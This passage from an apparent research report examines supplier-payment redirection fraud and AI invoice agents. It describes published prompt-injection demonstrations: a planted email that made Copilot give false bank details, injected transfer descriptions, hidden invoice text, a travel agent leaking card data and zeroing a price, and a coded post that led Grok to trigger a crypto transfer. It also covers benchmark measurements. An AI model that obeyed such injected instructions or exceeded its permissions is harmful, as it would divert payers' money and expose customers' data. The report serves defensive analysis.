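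The 94% is probably higher than the share of bank-detail changes that lead to a call, because it counts every organisation that has adopted the practice, including any whose staff skip it when busy. The 465 respondents were treasury professionals, who may not see what accounts payable clerks do each day. Of the respondents, 59% worked at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and small companies may call less often. In another account that AFP published, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox, and staff entered the new bank details before the treasury department could confirm them.

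A survey of 750 US finance and accounting employees by Yooz, which sells accounts payable software, is less reassuring. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 49% admitted they had trusted the apparent sender of an unusual payment request and approved it, or nearly approved it, without further checks. That figure includes people who stopped in time, and Yooz benefits commercially when companies worry about manual checks. The two surveys are compatible, though, because a company can have a callback rule that its staff sometimes break.

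Some organisations have no formal policy for verifying a change of bank details. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Finding for Recovery, Repaid Under Audit* (2025) describes a school payroll officer who relied on an email to change an employee's bank details, resulting in a loss of $1,291.64. The school district had no formal policy requiring verification until after the loss. Highland County, Ohio, sent $450,120.58 to a fraudulent account in two payments. The state had issued a bulletin in 2024 on handling such requests, and the Auditor of State found that the county had taken none of the recommended steps to verify the change.

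One reason clerks skip calls is that suppliers make so many genuine changes. Thayer Stewart, whose company PaymentWorks sells a system for managing suppliers and so has a commercial interest in the figure, told Nacha (2026) that half of a company's suppliers change their information in a given year. For a company with 10,000 suppliers, that would be 5,000 changes a year, or about 20 each working day. At fifteen minutes per call, checking them all would take five hours a day. Many of those changes will be new addresses or contact names, not new bank accounts, but even a fraction of that workload gives a busy clerk a reason to skip some calls.

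Nacha's rules now require American businesses that send ACH payments to maintain processes reasonably intended to identify payments induced under false pretences. Nacha's definition of false pretences includes lying about who owns the receiving account, so it covers supplier impersonation. The requirement took effect in 2026, in March for the largest payers and in June for the rest. It is risk-based and lets each business choose its own controls, so a company can comply without phoning every supplier.

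### Whether callbacks reduce losses

None of these surveys measures how much money callbacks save. AFP's effectiveness ratings are the opinions of people whose organisations use the method. PYMNTS's *AI Fights Back*, based on an October 2026 survey of 150 US treasury and finance executives, found that nearly six in ten companies with at least three AI fraud-detection tools said they stopped 90% or more of attempts before losing money, almost twice the share among companies with no such tools. But it doesn't compare companies that call their suppliers with companies that don't.

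Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway. Erie County and Baltimore both began requiring calls after they had been defrauded, so the organisations that call may be the ones criminals target most. Callbacks could then look useless or even harmful in the raw figures. A better study would follow individual change requests and record whether anyone called, where the phone number came from, and whether the request was false.

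The case for callbacks therefore rests mainly on how the fraud works. The fraud depends on the payer not talking to the real supplier, and a call to the right number puts them in touch. The Baltimore case supports this, since the contractor denied the change as soon as anyone asked. But one case doesn't show how often clerks under ordinary pressure would make the call or choose the right number.

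## What changes when an agent reads the invoice instead of a clerk?

A phone call to the real supplier stops this fraud whether a clerk or an agent opened the email. But an agent changes how a false request moves through the company before anyone makes that call, and some companies have set up their systems so that there is nobody to make it.

### The fraud, stage by stage

Criminals can reach an agent in almost the same way they reach a clerk. Suppliers need an address for their invoices, so criminals can find it too, and email from a hijacked mailbox passes authentication whether a clerk or an agent opens it. Companies can limit whose email an agent reads. Ramp, a US company that sells software for paying suppliers, lets customers choose whether its inbox agent reads email from anyone, from employees and suppliers, or from employees only. Admitting only employees and suppliers should keep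 out most strangers, but not a criminal writing from a supplier's real account. Hidden text in the invoice is a new problem, because an agent may receive everything in the file, while a clerk sees only what appears on screen.

To get an agent to act on a false claim, a fraudster needs much the same details as with a clerk: a real supplier, a real order and the right amount. Pressure may work less well, because an agent isn't worried about annoying a supplier or finishing work on time. But a clerk who talks to the supplier's bookkeeper every month may notice that an email doesn't sound like her, while an agent has only the records its tools can open. Prompt injection adds a method of attack that doesn't depend on plausibility. A clerk would find an instruction in a supplier's invoice to skip the callback bizarre, but an agent may treat it as coming from its operator.

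A false bank account number in the supplier record does the same damage whether a clerk or an agent reads the invoice, but an agent may make it easier to put there. Companies usually separate the job of processing invoices from the job of editing supplier records. Giving both jobs to one agent removes that separation, but it is tempting because the agent can then finish the task without waiting for anyone. Using two agents with separate permissions formally restores the separation, but if both run on the same model, an email that deceives one may well deceive the other.

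When releasing a payment, the approver sees a tidy draft and may never open the email behind it. Microsoft's Payables Agent attaches a tip to each field that needs review, giving the agent's reasons for the value. *Payables Agent overview (preview)* recommends these tips as a way to "gain trust and confidence" in the agent's work. They help catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong cost category. But if the agent took a value from a criminal's email, its explanation will be based on that email too.

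An agent could lengthen or shorten the delay before the fraud is discovered. The supplier still raises the alarm when the money doesn't arrive, but an agent may now answer. Ramp's inbox agent drafts replies to suppliers, and *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the business research firm Forrester, describes agents that answer routine supplier enquiries in real time. If the furniture firm asks about an overdue invoice, an agent that consults the payment records could reply, accurately, that the city paid last Tuesday. The firm might then spend days looking for the money at its own bank while the criminal moves it out of reach. A better-designed agent would connect the complaint with the recent change of account and alert someone at once, which a busy clerk might not do.

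### The confused deputy

David C's term for language models, "confusable deputy", comes from an older one, the confused deputy, which means a trusted program that uses its own permissions for an outsider. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the idea to an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file in which it should save debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

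Hardy attributes the compiler's mistake to its having authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence to write in the directory, with no way to keep them separate. Nobody had tampered with it. An invoice agent is in a similar position. The account number comes from whoever wrote the email, and the permission to edit supplier records comes from the payer. When the agent saves the number, the accounting software checks the agent's permission, not the sender's.

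Discussions of AI agents usually apply the term "confused deputy" to prompt injection. Eftsure, which sells payment verification, describes a hypothetical example in *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*: an invoice whose notes field contains text that the agent reads as an instruction to change the supplier's bank account. Tymshare's customer, however, filled in an ordinary blank with the name of a file that was off limits, which is closer to a false claim than to a hidden instruction. So an agent can be a confused deputy even if it never mistakes data for instructions.

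Hardy's solution was for the customer to hand over the permission together with the file, so that the compiler could save the notes only where the customer could. David C reports a similar rule for language models from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can ask the payer to use a new account number but can't edit the payer's records, so an agent reading the supplier's email could only pass on the request. The rule has to apply to whoever wrote the text, even if someone else forwards it, because the account number in a supplier's invoice still comes from outside when an employee sends it to the agent. Someone also still has to check any request the agent passes on, because it may be false.

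### Four degrees of authority

How much damage a deceived agent can do depends largely on its permissions, which fall into four broad degrees.

| Degree | What the agent may do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarises mail | Report what messages contain and answer questions about them | Edits the supplier record, prepares the payment and releases it |
| 2. Drafts a record change | Prepare the new details for approval | Approves the change and releases the payment |
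| 3. Edits the supplier record | Save the new details without approval | Releases the payment |
| 4. Releases payments | Send the money | Nothing before the money leaves, unless the company adds a step |

One agent can have different levels of authority for different tasks. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a proposal for introducing agents at small and medium-sized companies, describes an invoice agent that checks supplier data, compares the invoice with the purchase order and goods receipt, and prepares a proposal for approval. The agent can't change supplier records at all, and it can't release payments above a threshold on its own. This leaves open whether it may release smaller ones.

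The risk of this fraud depends on an agent's combination of permissions rather than its level of authority in the table. An agent that can release payments only to accounts already on file can't send money to a new one. But if it can also edit the supplier record, it can put a new account on file and then pay it.

### What the products on sale may do

Forrester says that "agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not". It reports that many organisations already capture invoice data without human involvement, while the use of agents against fraud is at an earlier stage. The published documentation is mostly consistent with this, describing agents that prepare work and people who approve it, though the software varies in how strictly it requires approval.

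Microsoft's Supplier Communications Agent works at the second degree for purchase orders. It reads a supplier's email, matches the contents to fields in the order and proposes changes for a person to review (Microsoft, *Review and apply purchase order changes received in vendor emails*).

The Payables Agent also prepares drafts. Microsoft classes creating a supplier and converting a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions, and requires a person to approve both. Other protections depend on settings. In the preview version, a supervisor reviewed each incoming email before the agent extracted the invoice data. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* describes that review as a checkbox in the version now generally available, and Microsoft doesn't state whether it is selected by default. By default, the agent has only the permissions it needs to process invoices, but an administrator can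 assign it a copy of the permission set with broader permissions.

Blocking the supplier records that the Payables Agent creates does little against payment redirection, which usually targets a supplier the company already has. Controls on existing bank details are more relevant, and these belong to the accounting software rather than the agent. In Dynamics 365 Finance, another Microsoft accounting product, a company can choose bank-account fields that require approval, and Microsoft explains that edits to them are held as proposed changes. Approval matters, according to Microsoft's *Set up bank accounts and bank account approvals for vendors*, because a payment to a wrong but valid account number will still go through. The company has to create this approval workflow itself. Odoo, another maker of business software, has a safer default. According to its *Trusted accounts (send money)*, every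 account is untrusted until a user marks it as trusted.

*Vendor Management Agent AI Use case*, from the automation software company Automation Anywhere, describes an agent that edits supplier records and sorts change requests by risk. The agent handles new contact details and office addresses by itself, and sends changes of bank details to a person. But callbacks rely on the saved contact details, so if a fraudster has already had the agent save a false phone number, the person reviewing the bank change could call the fraudster. ServiceNow's *Supplier data steward AI agent* describes an agent that verifies new suppliers' details, looks for duplicates and creates their records.

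Ramp's software can take an emailed invoice most of the way to payment. Its inbox feature, still in beta, turns eligible invoices into draft bills. If the customer allows it, Ramp then converts a draft into a bill automatically, as long as all policy checks pass and its software has categorised the supplier's recent bills accurately. It won't do so if the supplier has little history, the bill has no approver, or the bill has an elevated fraud warning that nobody has dismissed. The bill still goes through the customer's approval process.

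According to Ramp's *Bill Pay approvals*, changing a bill's destination account always restarts approval, and customers can't turn this off. They can choose whether to stop people from approving bills they created. For recurring bills, the person who sets up the series can have every bill after the first approved automatically. Customers can also require a separate approval before the money leaves. According to Ramp's *Bill Pay payment release*, this feature is part of the Ramp Plus plan, and an administrator has to enable it. Even then, if the customer sets up a payment route with no release step, Ramp sends the money as soon as the bill is approved.

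Intuit's QuickBooks accounting software offers approval workflows only on higher plans, and Intuit warns that after some downgrades, staff can pay bills that previously needed approval. An agent connected to such an account would presumably face fewer checks too.

Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* describes an agent that helps staff schedule payment runs. Oracle offered it to selected customers in early 2026. A user must review and confirm each draft schedule before anything happens.

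Assistants not built specifically for invoices leave more of these choices to the user. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* announced a package that connects Claude models to services including QuickBooks and PayPal. The announcement says owners approve before anything "sends, posts, or pays", but can let a task run from start to finish once they are ready. The later product page, Anthropic's *Claude for small business*, says the user chooses how often Claude asks for approval and that workflows can run from a forwarded email.

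The clearest example of a tool for releasing payments is a connector for Mercury, which provides business bank accounts. One of its functions, listed in the directory Glama, sends money by ACH, wire or cheque to a recipient already set up in the account. The function's description includes an instruction to confirm the amount, recipient and payment method with the user first, but a model can fail to follow it. The approval policy in the customer's Mercury account determines whether the money leaves at once, and the connector can't enforce that policy. A second function always sends the payment to a person for approval, so a cautious company could give its agent only that one.

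### A $48,000 invoice at each degree

Suppose the furniture firm delivers a larger order and the city owes it $48,000. A criminal who controls the firm's mailbox sends the genuine invoice with a new account number and a note that the firm has changed banks. The purchase order, receiving document and invoice all agree. The note about changing banks is a false claim, but the criminal could also hide instructions to the agent in the file.

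An agent that only summarises mail reports that the firm has billed $48,000 and changed banks. The clerk edits the supplier record, so the clerk's callback still stops the fraud. But if the clerk then asks for the firm's account number, the agent may give the one in the latest email without mentioning that the supplier record contains a different one. If the clerk asks whether anyone has confirmed the change, the agent may say yes because the email contains that claim or hidden instructions to say so. Security researchers have publicly demonstrated wrong answers of this kind. The agent has no permission to change anything, but a clerk who would distrust the claim in a supplier's email may accept it from the company's own software and skip the call.

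An agent that drafts record changes would show a manager the new account number, perhaps beside the old one. The manager's callback to the supplier is then the check that stops the payment. Comparing the draft with the email would not reveal the fraud, because the agent copied the number correctly. Approval therefore helps only if the manager checks the number against a reliable source other than the email.

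When the agent edits the supplier record, the false account number is in place before anyone reviews it. The invoice passes the three-way match, and a manager approves the furniture purchase. A rule that sends bank changes to a person, like Automation Anywhere's, would return the case to the drafting stage and give someone a chance to call the supplier. Without such a rule, the city depends on an account-name check or a fraud warning before it releases the payment. Ramp's mandatory reapproval would help if the account changed after someone had submitted the bill. If the record changed first, the bill would contain the false number from the start and probably wouldn't trigger reapproval.

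An agent that can both edit the record and release payments could save the new account number and send the $48,000 within minutes. Only settings outside the agent could then stop the payment, such as an approval rule at the bank or a delay on first payments to new accounts. If the bank required approval for payments over $25,000, a person would review this one, but it would go through without review if the limit were $50,000. If the city has no such control, the furniture firm's bookkeeper will probably be the first person to notice, as in Eftsure's hypothetical.

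### Expected loss

The expected loss is the average loss over many repetitions of the same situation:

Expected loss = attempts × chance the reader acts × chance the independent check misses × amount × share not recovered

The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose a company receives 20 fraud attempts in a year, and the reader acts on 5% of them. An independent check, such as a callback, misses one false request in five. Each payment is $123,000, about the mean loss per BEC complaint to the FBI in 2025, and the company fails to recover 70% of the money.

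20 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $123,000 × 0.7 = $17,220

Without the independent check, the chance of a miss is 1 and the expected loss is $86,100.

Companies will have to decide whether a more reliable reader justifies dropping the callback, and the formula can help. If an agent acted on only 2.5% of attempts, half the original rate, but the company stopped calling suppliers, its expected loss would rise from $17,220 to $43,050. To break even without the callback, the agent would have to act on no more than 1% of attempts, a fifth of the original rate. If the company kept the callback and used the 2.5% agent, the expected loss would fall to $8,610.

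The calculation works only if the check is independent. Strictly, the third input is the chance that the check misses a request that has already deceived the reader. If the same agent just rereads the same email, that chance could be close to 1, and the company has little more protection than with no check.

### Whether agents are safer than clerks

One argument for using agents is that busy clerks skip verification calls, while an agent can apply the same steps to every invoice. It can also compare each invoice with every earlier one from that supplier. Ramp's *Bill Pay Fraud* describes automated scans that use dozens of risk factors and flag new or changed bank details, unusual amounts, and suppliers that Ramp hasn't verified across its network. A clerk couldn't check suppliers across other companies' accounts in this way.

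When a criminal alters a genuine invoice, the account number may be the only thing that differs from past invoices, and it also differs when a supplier changes banks. Software that compares invoices can flag the new number but can't distinguish fraud from a real change of bank. Ramp therefore recommends contacting the supplier through a separate channel after a warning. Users can dismiss warnings, but Ramp asks for a reason when they dismiss a high-severity one and records who dismissed each warning.

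An agent may be more consistent than a clerk, whose accuracy might vary over an afternoon. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence on agents' consistency. It uses simulated company systems in which an agent receives a request and must check the records to find out whether it may carry it out. In one task, a supervisor asks for approval of a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's limit was 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000, and the right answer depends on whether the notice has taken effect yet. In a controlled study of six models, irrelevant changes to names, identifiers and the order of records altered the average success rate by only about one percentage point.

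In the same study, models took an action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that it was not permitted, and in 10.3% when the deciding evidence was missing. This may matter for payment redirection because payers often lack the deciding evidence. Nothing in their own files can show whether a supplier has really changed banks. But most of the difference came from four privacy tasks, and on the other tasks it was small enough to be due to chance, so the result may not carry over to payments.

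The case against agents is that identical agents can all make the same mistake. Suppose a criminal sends one email to twenty companies, each with a 5% chance of accepting it. If twenty clerks decide independently, one company will accept it on average, and all twenty almost never will. If all twenty companies use the same agent with the same settings, and it responds to the email in the same way every time, the average is still one company, but there is a 5% chance that all twenty accept the email and a 95% chance that none do. Worse, a criminal who learns that an email worked at one company has reason to expect it to work at the others.

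Real agents won't be quite so uniform, since companies give them different instructions and records, and a model can give different answers to the same question. But different models can also share a weakness. On one of Zhao and Lin's privacy tasks, all six models acted at least once when the deciding evidence was missing, and they did so in 26 of 36 runs overall.

Clerks aren't fully independent of one another either. The three Baltimore employees who approved parts of the same fraud all worked under procedures that didn't require a call. An agent could make such a department safer by flagging the new account and holding the payment until someone called, but it would increase the risk if staff treated the lack of a warning as a reason not to call.

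## What have public demonstrations against finance assistants shown?

In August 2024, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed that one email from an outsider could make a company's AI assistant give an employee a criminal's account number. They did not have to break into a mailbox or change a supplier record. Other researchers have since deceived banking assistants and a booking agent, and in May 2026 an outsider tricked two connected AI systems into sending real money, in cryptocurrency. Many of these researchers sell defenses against such attacks and have little reason to publicize failed attempts, so the published cases are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

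### False supplier details from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches the employee's emails and files for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Those emails include messages from strangers, so Zenity's researchers needed only an employee's email address to send text that Copilot could retrieve.

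Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes an email that contained false bank details for a supplier and instructions meant for Copilot. When the user asked Copilot for the supplier's details to make a wire transfer, Copilot gave the attacker's account and cited a reputable-looking file as its source. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gives the same account in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but the two accounts aren't independent because Zenity worked with MITRE on the entry. However, Fortune (2024) also reported on the talk in which Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, presented five ways to manipulate Copilot.

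The account number in the email was a false claim, and the instructions were a prompt injection that made Copilot rely on the email and ignore the company's other files.

The citation made the wrong answer more convincing. Users of AI assistants are often told to check the sources, and here Copilot supplied one. Zenity Labs lists several forms of manipulated citation, including a correct citation attached to the wrong data. A clerk who only glanced at the file's name would probably have found it reassuring, though one who opened the file to look for the account number might have noticed that it wasn't there.

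The researchers demonstrated only that Copilot gave the wrong account, and no money moved. MITRE lists the case as an "exercise", although Zenity Labs' summary ends with the victim transferring funds to the attacker. Money would have been lost only if someone had then paid that account. A clerk who pays through the accounting software uses the account number in the supplier record and has little reason to ask Copilot for one. The danger is greater for an employee who sets up a one-off wire by hand.

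Microsoft said publicly in 2024 that it was investigating and continuously improving its protections. MITRE's entry, last revised in November 2025, mentions no specific fix. Microsoft did fix a later weakness, EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract data through Copilot without the user clicking anything. According to *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May or June 2025. Microsoft has also published advice on reducing the risks of AI agents, based on controls in its Copilot Studio and Agent 365 products.

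It remains unclear whether Zenity's attack would still work. The EchoLeak repair concerned data leaving the company, and a false account number causes harm even if no data leaves. However, Microsoft has had more than two years to change Copilot, so a demonstration from 2024 is poor evidence about the version companies use now.

### Text that arrives with a payment

Anyone who sends a bank transfer can attach a short description, which the recipient's bank displays beside the amount. Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, used this field to deceive the assistant in an unnamed European bank's app.

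The researchers sent a customer a transfer of a cent or two. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the transfer's description and displayed a phishing message asking them to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app, and such messages can mention the customer's real transactions. Customers who have learned to distrust emails asking them to log in have much less reason to distrust the bank's app.

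This was a controlled demonstration, and no customer lost money. The bank already had filters against prompt injection, but the description looked too much like an ordinary one for them to catch. The bank then added further protections, and Blue41 says it and the bank confirmed that these resolved the problem. Blue41 lists several measures it discussed with the bank, such as limiting the links the assistant can show, but does not say which ones the bank adopted.

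A criminal who steals a bank login can make payments directly, which is a different crime from redirecting one. The case still matters for payables agents because the text arrived in a transaction description. Ramp's customers can limit whose email an agent reads, but that has no effect on the descriptions in a bank statement. An agent that reads a company's transactions can therefore receive text from anyone who pays the company.

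Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the assistant at the security firm's own business bank, which it also leaves unnamed. The assistant could look up customer data and perform tasks such as saving a new payee. Its chat window sometimes treated text in the assistant's replies as web code, so an outsider who got the assistant to repeat the right text could run a program inside the customer's logged-in session. This type of flaw is called cross-site scripting and is much older than language models.

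In one test, the researchers hid text in a PDF invoice. The user uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, and the researchers then gained control of the session. In another, they put the text in the reference fields of two one-cent transfers, and a question about the month's transactions triggered the attack.

The invoice test is stronger evidence than the transfer test. In the recorded version of the transfer test, the researchers repeated some of the instructions when they questioned the assistant, because they were wary of sending too many test payments through a live banking system. They did not show that the references alone would have been enough.

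In both tests the program retrieved only the user's email address. Positive Security says that nothing limited the program's actions in the session, and that only multi-factor authentication could still have stopped it from emptying the account. Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and heard nothing for two days. After a reminder, the bank acknowledged the report and announced a fix less than three hours later. In a quick retest, the chat window seemed to display such text harmlessly. The bank had at first misclassified the flaw as one that customers could only use against themselves.

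The invoice test is the demonstration closest to the daily work of an accounts payable department, since companies upload suppliers' invoices and ask for the payee to be added. But the fix would not stop an ordinary redirection fraud. Positive Security did not test this case, but if a criminal altered the account number on a genuine invoice and a customer uploaded it, the assistant would presumably add the criminal's account as a payee, as the customer had asked.

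### Agents that gave away or changed records

In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes testing an agent it had built for the test with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool that lets employees make agents without writing code. The agent took travel bookings. Tenable gave it restrictive instructions and filled its records with invented customers and card numbers.

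The researchers then posed as a customer and typed to the agent directly, not by email. The agent gave them other customers' booking records, including card details, and cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. No real customer or money was involved. Tenable reports no response from Microsoft, which may have had little to fix because Tenable chose the agent's permissions itself.

The price change was possible because the permission that let the agent edit a booking's dates and number of guests also covered its price. Supplier records pose the same problem if an agent meant to correct postal addresses can also change the bank account number. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's edits to specific fields, which would protect the account number even if someone manipulated the agent into trying to change it.

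Other demonstrations ended in leaked data. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how hijacking another Copilot Studio agent led to "full data exfiltration", meaning that an outsider could extract its data. MITRE describes a test in which a malicious email reached an inbox connected to ChatGPT, which then searched the mailbox and disclosed messages and contacts to the researchers. MITRE's catalogue also includes Morris II, a March 2024 experiment in which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi used an email to make an AI email assistant include private data in its replies and spread the malicious instructions to other assistants.

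A leak of this kind moves no money, but it could help with a later fraud. If an assistant discloses its owner's correspondence, a criminal could learn who owes what without needing the mailbox password.

### The hidden request for $5,000

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by its researcher Mayur Sewani. One of the ten web pages contained a hidden comment instructing AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another tried to steer agents towards a donation link. Reports that hidden text on the web had tried to take $5,000 from AI assistants trace back to this article.

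The text was real, but Sewani doesn't report that any agent paid. He infers from the exact amount and link that the author meant the instructions to be used immediately. He may be right, but a prank or another researcher's test could be just as exact. Several of the other nine pages look like jokes or protests by people who don't want AI systems reading their sites, and one asks for a poem. Google's researchers also found pranks among the hidden instructions they collected, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

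Hidden instructions are also rare on web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed instructions to AI systems on 11,700 pages, about one address in 100,000. In the paper's tests, models complied at most 8% of the time. An agent that only reads supplier invoices would be unlikely to come across such a page. The $5,000 request was also not payment redirection, because nobody owed the money.

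With no particular assistant involved, there was no maker to respond. Forcepoint says its products block the ten addresses for its customers.

### The tokens that left Grok's wallet

A second report concerned a $204,000 loss linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The transfer happened, but the amount is uncertain. *Infinite Loop#31*, FinBox's newsletter about lending software, gives the figure without a source. It also says the attacker used a coding prompt, which doesn't match the other accounts.

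CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* is the fullest of these reports. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, lets users of the social network X move funds by posting messages to its bot. It automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including Grok's. In early May 2026, an X user posted a coded message. Grok reportedly decoded it in a public reply addressed to Bankr's bot and containing a payment instruction. The bot then sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker.

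The attacker needed only a public X account to reach Grok. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker also widened the agent's authority before using it, by giving the wallet a membership token that activated its full transfer capabilities.

The estimates differ mainly because people valued the tokens differently. CryptoSlate values them at $155,000 to $200,000, BeInCrypto at about $174,000, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) at $150,000 to $200,000. The last two rely on press coverage, so they add little independent support. Better evidence comes from the public blockchain, which records the transfer, and from Bankr's team, which acknowledged that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the instruction. The exact wording is harder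 to establish because the original post has been deleted.

A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned. By CryptoSlate's valuation, the rest was worth roughly $31,000 to $40,000. The recovery depended on the person who had taken the tokens, whereas a bank might have been able to freeze a wire transfer.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one AI system from passing injected commands to another. The developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one and pointed wallet owners to existing controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on X replies. CryptoSlate reports no change by xAI.

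This was theft from a wallet rather than payment redirection, because Grok did not owe anyone the 3 billion tokens. But it is a real example of a confused deputy moving money, since the bot acted on the authority of Grok's account when the payment instruction had come from a stranger. David C reports a rule that lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text. Under that rule, the bot could not have spent Grok's tokens on the stranger's instruction, however many systems repeated it.

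### The demonstration behind the Jamaica Observer column

*Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, a column by the consultant Peta-Gaye Hardy (2026) in the Jamaica Observer in August, is about "a security demonstration this month". The column opens with a company that pays a genuine supplier's invoice into a new account because of an email from the managing director's own address. The demonstration was probably the one in Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), which appeared on 4 August and describes much the same fraud.

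Barracuda, which sells email security, simulated an intruder who had taken over an employee's mailbox and could use the Copilot assistant inside it. Copilot helped the intruder identify the chief executive and write a convincing phishing email, which the intruder used to take over the chief executive's mailbox too. There, Copilot summarised recent financial emails and found a $247,500 wire awaiting final approval. The intruder had Copilot write to the finance team in the chief executive's style, asking them to change the recipient's bank details. The finance team made the change and sent the payment to the intruder's account.

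This is payment redirection in the strict sense, because the payment was already due and only the account changed. But the intruder was using Copilot, and it was finance staff who accepted the false account number. No company lost $247,500. Barracuda calls the exercise a simulation, and IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* calls it a controlled test, so it doesn't show how often a real finance team would agree to such a request.

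Barracuda does not report a response from Microsoft or identify a flaw for Microsoft to fix. It says the assistant gave the intruder no new privileges and that the attack would apply equally to other assistants. The assistant instead saved the intruder time. An intruder with a stolen password could already search a mailbox for pending payments, but reading months of correspondence is slow, and the owner may notice the intrusion in the meantime.

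The intruder also diverted the finance team's replies, so any question emailed to the chief executive would have gone to the intruder. A callback to the payee would have exposed the change, and a call to the chief executive probably would have too.

### Invoice assistants in OWASP's material

Security companies sometimes describe deceived invoice assistants as an established type of incident. The idea is connected with OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community behind widely used lists of software risks. Its list for AI agents (OWASP, 2025) includes "human-agent trust exploitation", in which polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. OWASP says the listed risks are not theoretical, but while its summary names an example for some of them, it names none for this one.

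PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a glossary entry by a security vendor, says "invoice copilot fraud" illustrates this risk in production. It gives no company, date or amount, so readers can't check whether the phrase refers to a real loss.

OWASP also has a training system called FinBot, a supplier management system with deliberate weaknesses for students to exploit and repair. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), from a workshop on the system, gives the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the description says the chief financial officer has already approved it. This deception can work as a plain lie, with no command hidden in the invoice. The example was written for teaching, and the workshop material does not identify a company that paid such an invoice.

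### Has a company's invoice agent paid a criminal?

No confirmed public case involves a company's invoice agent paying a criminal. The one confirmed transfer by a deceived AI system came from a cryptocurrency wallet. The one demonstration of redirecting a payment like those made to suppliers relied on people to change the account.

Such a fraud may still have happened without anyone reporting it. Most invoice agents on sale leave a person to release the payment. If an agent copied a false account number into a draft and a manager approved it, the company might record the loss as the manager's mistake. Companies also have little reason to publicise these losses, and the FBI's AI tag would not distinguish them from other cases.

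The table sorts the cases by the furthest outcome that the evidence supports. Tenable's test appears twice because it produced two different outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | Real money moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Copilot gave false supplier bank details (Zenity Labs); a bank's assistant displayed a phishing message (Blue41) | No, both were tests |
| Data leak | A hijacked banking session revealed the user's email address (Positive Security); a travel agent disclosed invented card details (Tenable); ChatGPT disclosed mailbox contents (MITRE) | No, all were tests |
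| Prepared payment | No confirmed case. The closest are a trip price cut to $0 (Tenable) and a wrongly approved invoice in a training example (Oakley and Modalavalasa) | No |
| Completed transfer by an AI system | Bankr's bot sent tokens from Grok's wallet (CryptoSlate) | Yes, about $155,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back |
| Completed transfer by people | Finance staff redirected a $247,500 wire (Barracuda) | No, it was a simulation |
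| Attempt with no known victim | Hidden web text asked AI agents for $5,000 (Sewani) | None reported |

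## How often do agents obey instructions hidden in what they read?

Public demonstrations show that hidden instructions can work, but measuring how often they work requires controlled tests. In these tests, recent models almost never obey the instructions in standard attacks, but several have obeyed more than half the time when the attacker tailored the email to the agent.

### How a controlled test works

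AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used set of tests. In its banking tasks, the agent is a personal assistant that pays bills, refunds contacts and schedules payments from a simulated account.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill. In something the agent will read, such as the description of a past transaction, the tester has planted an instruction to send money to another account. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that when the agent finishes, a program examines its tool calls and the final state of the simulated account to see whether it carried out the planted instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did. A separate score, utility, records whether the agent completed the user's task. An agent can pay both the bill and the attacker, so a high utility score doesn't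 show that an agent is safe.

The banking part of AgentDojo combines 16 tasks with 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 pairs (*AutoDojo*, 2026). The whole benchmark has 949 pairs, and 560 of them belong to a group of office tasks called Workspace (*SecOPD*, 2026). An overall AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence of how agents handle payments.

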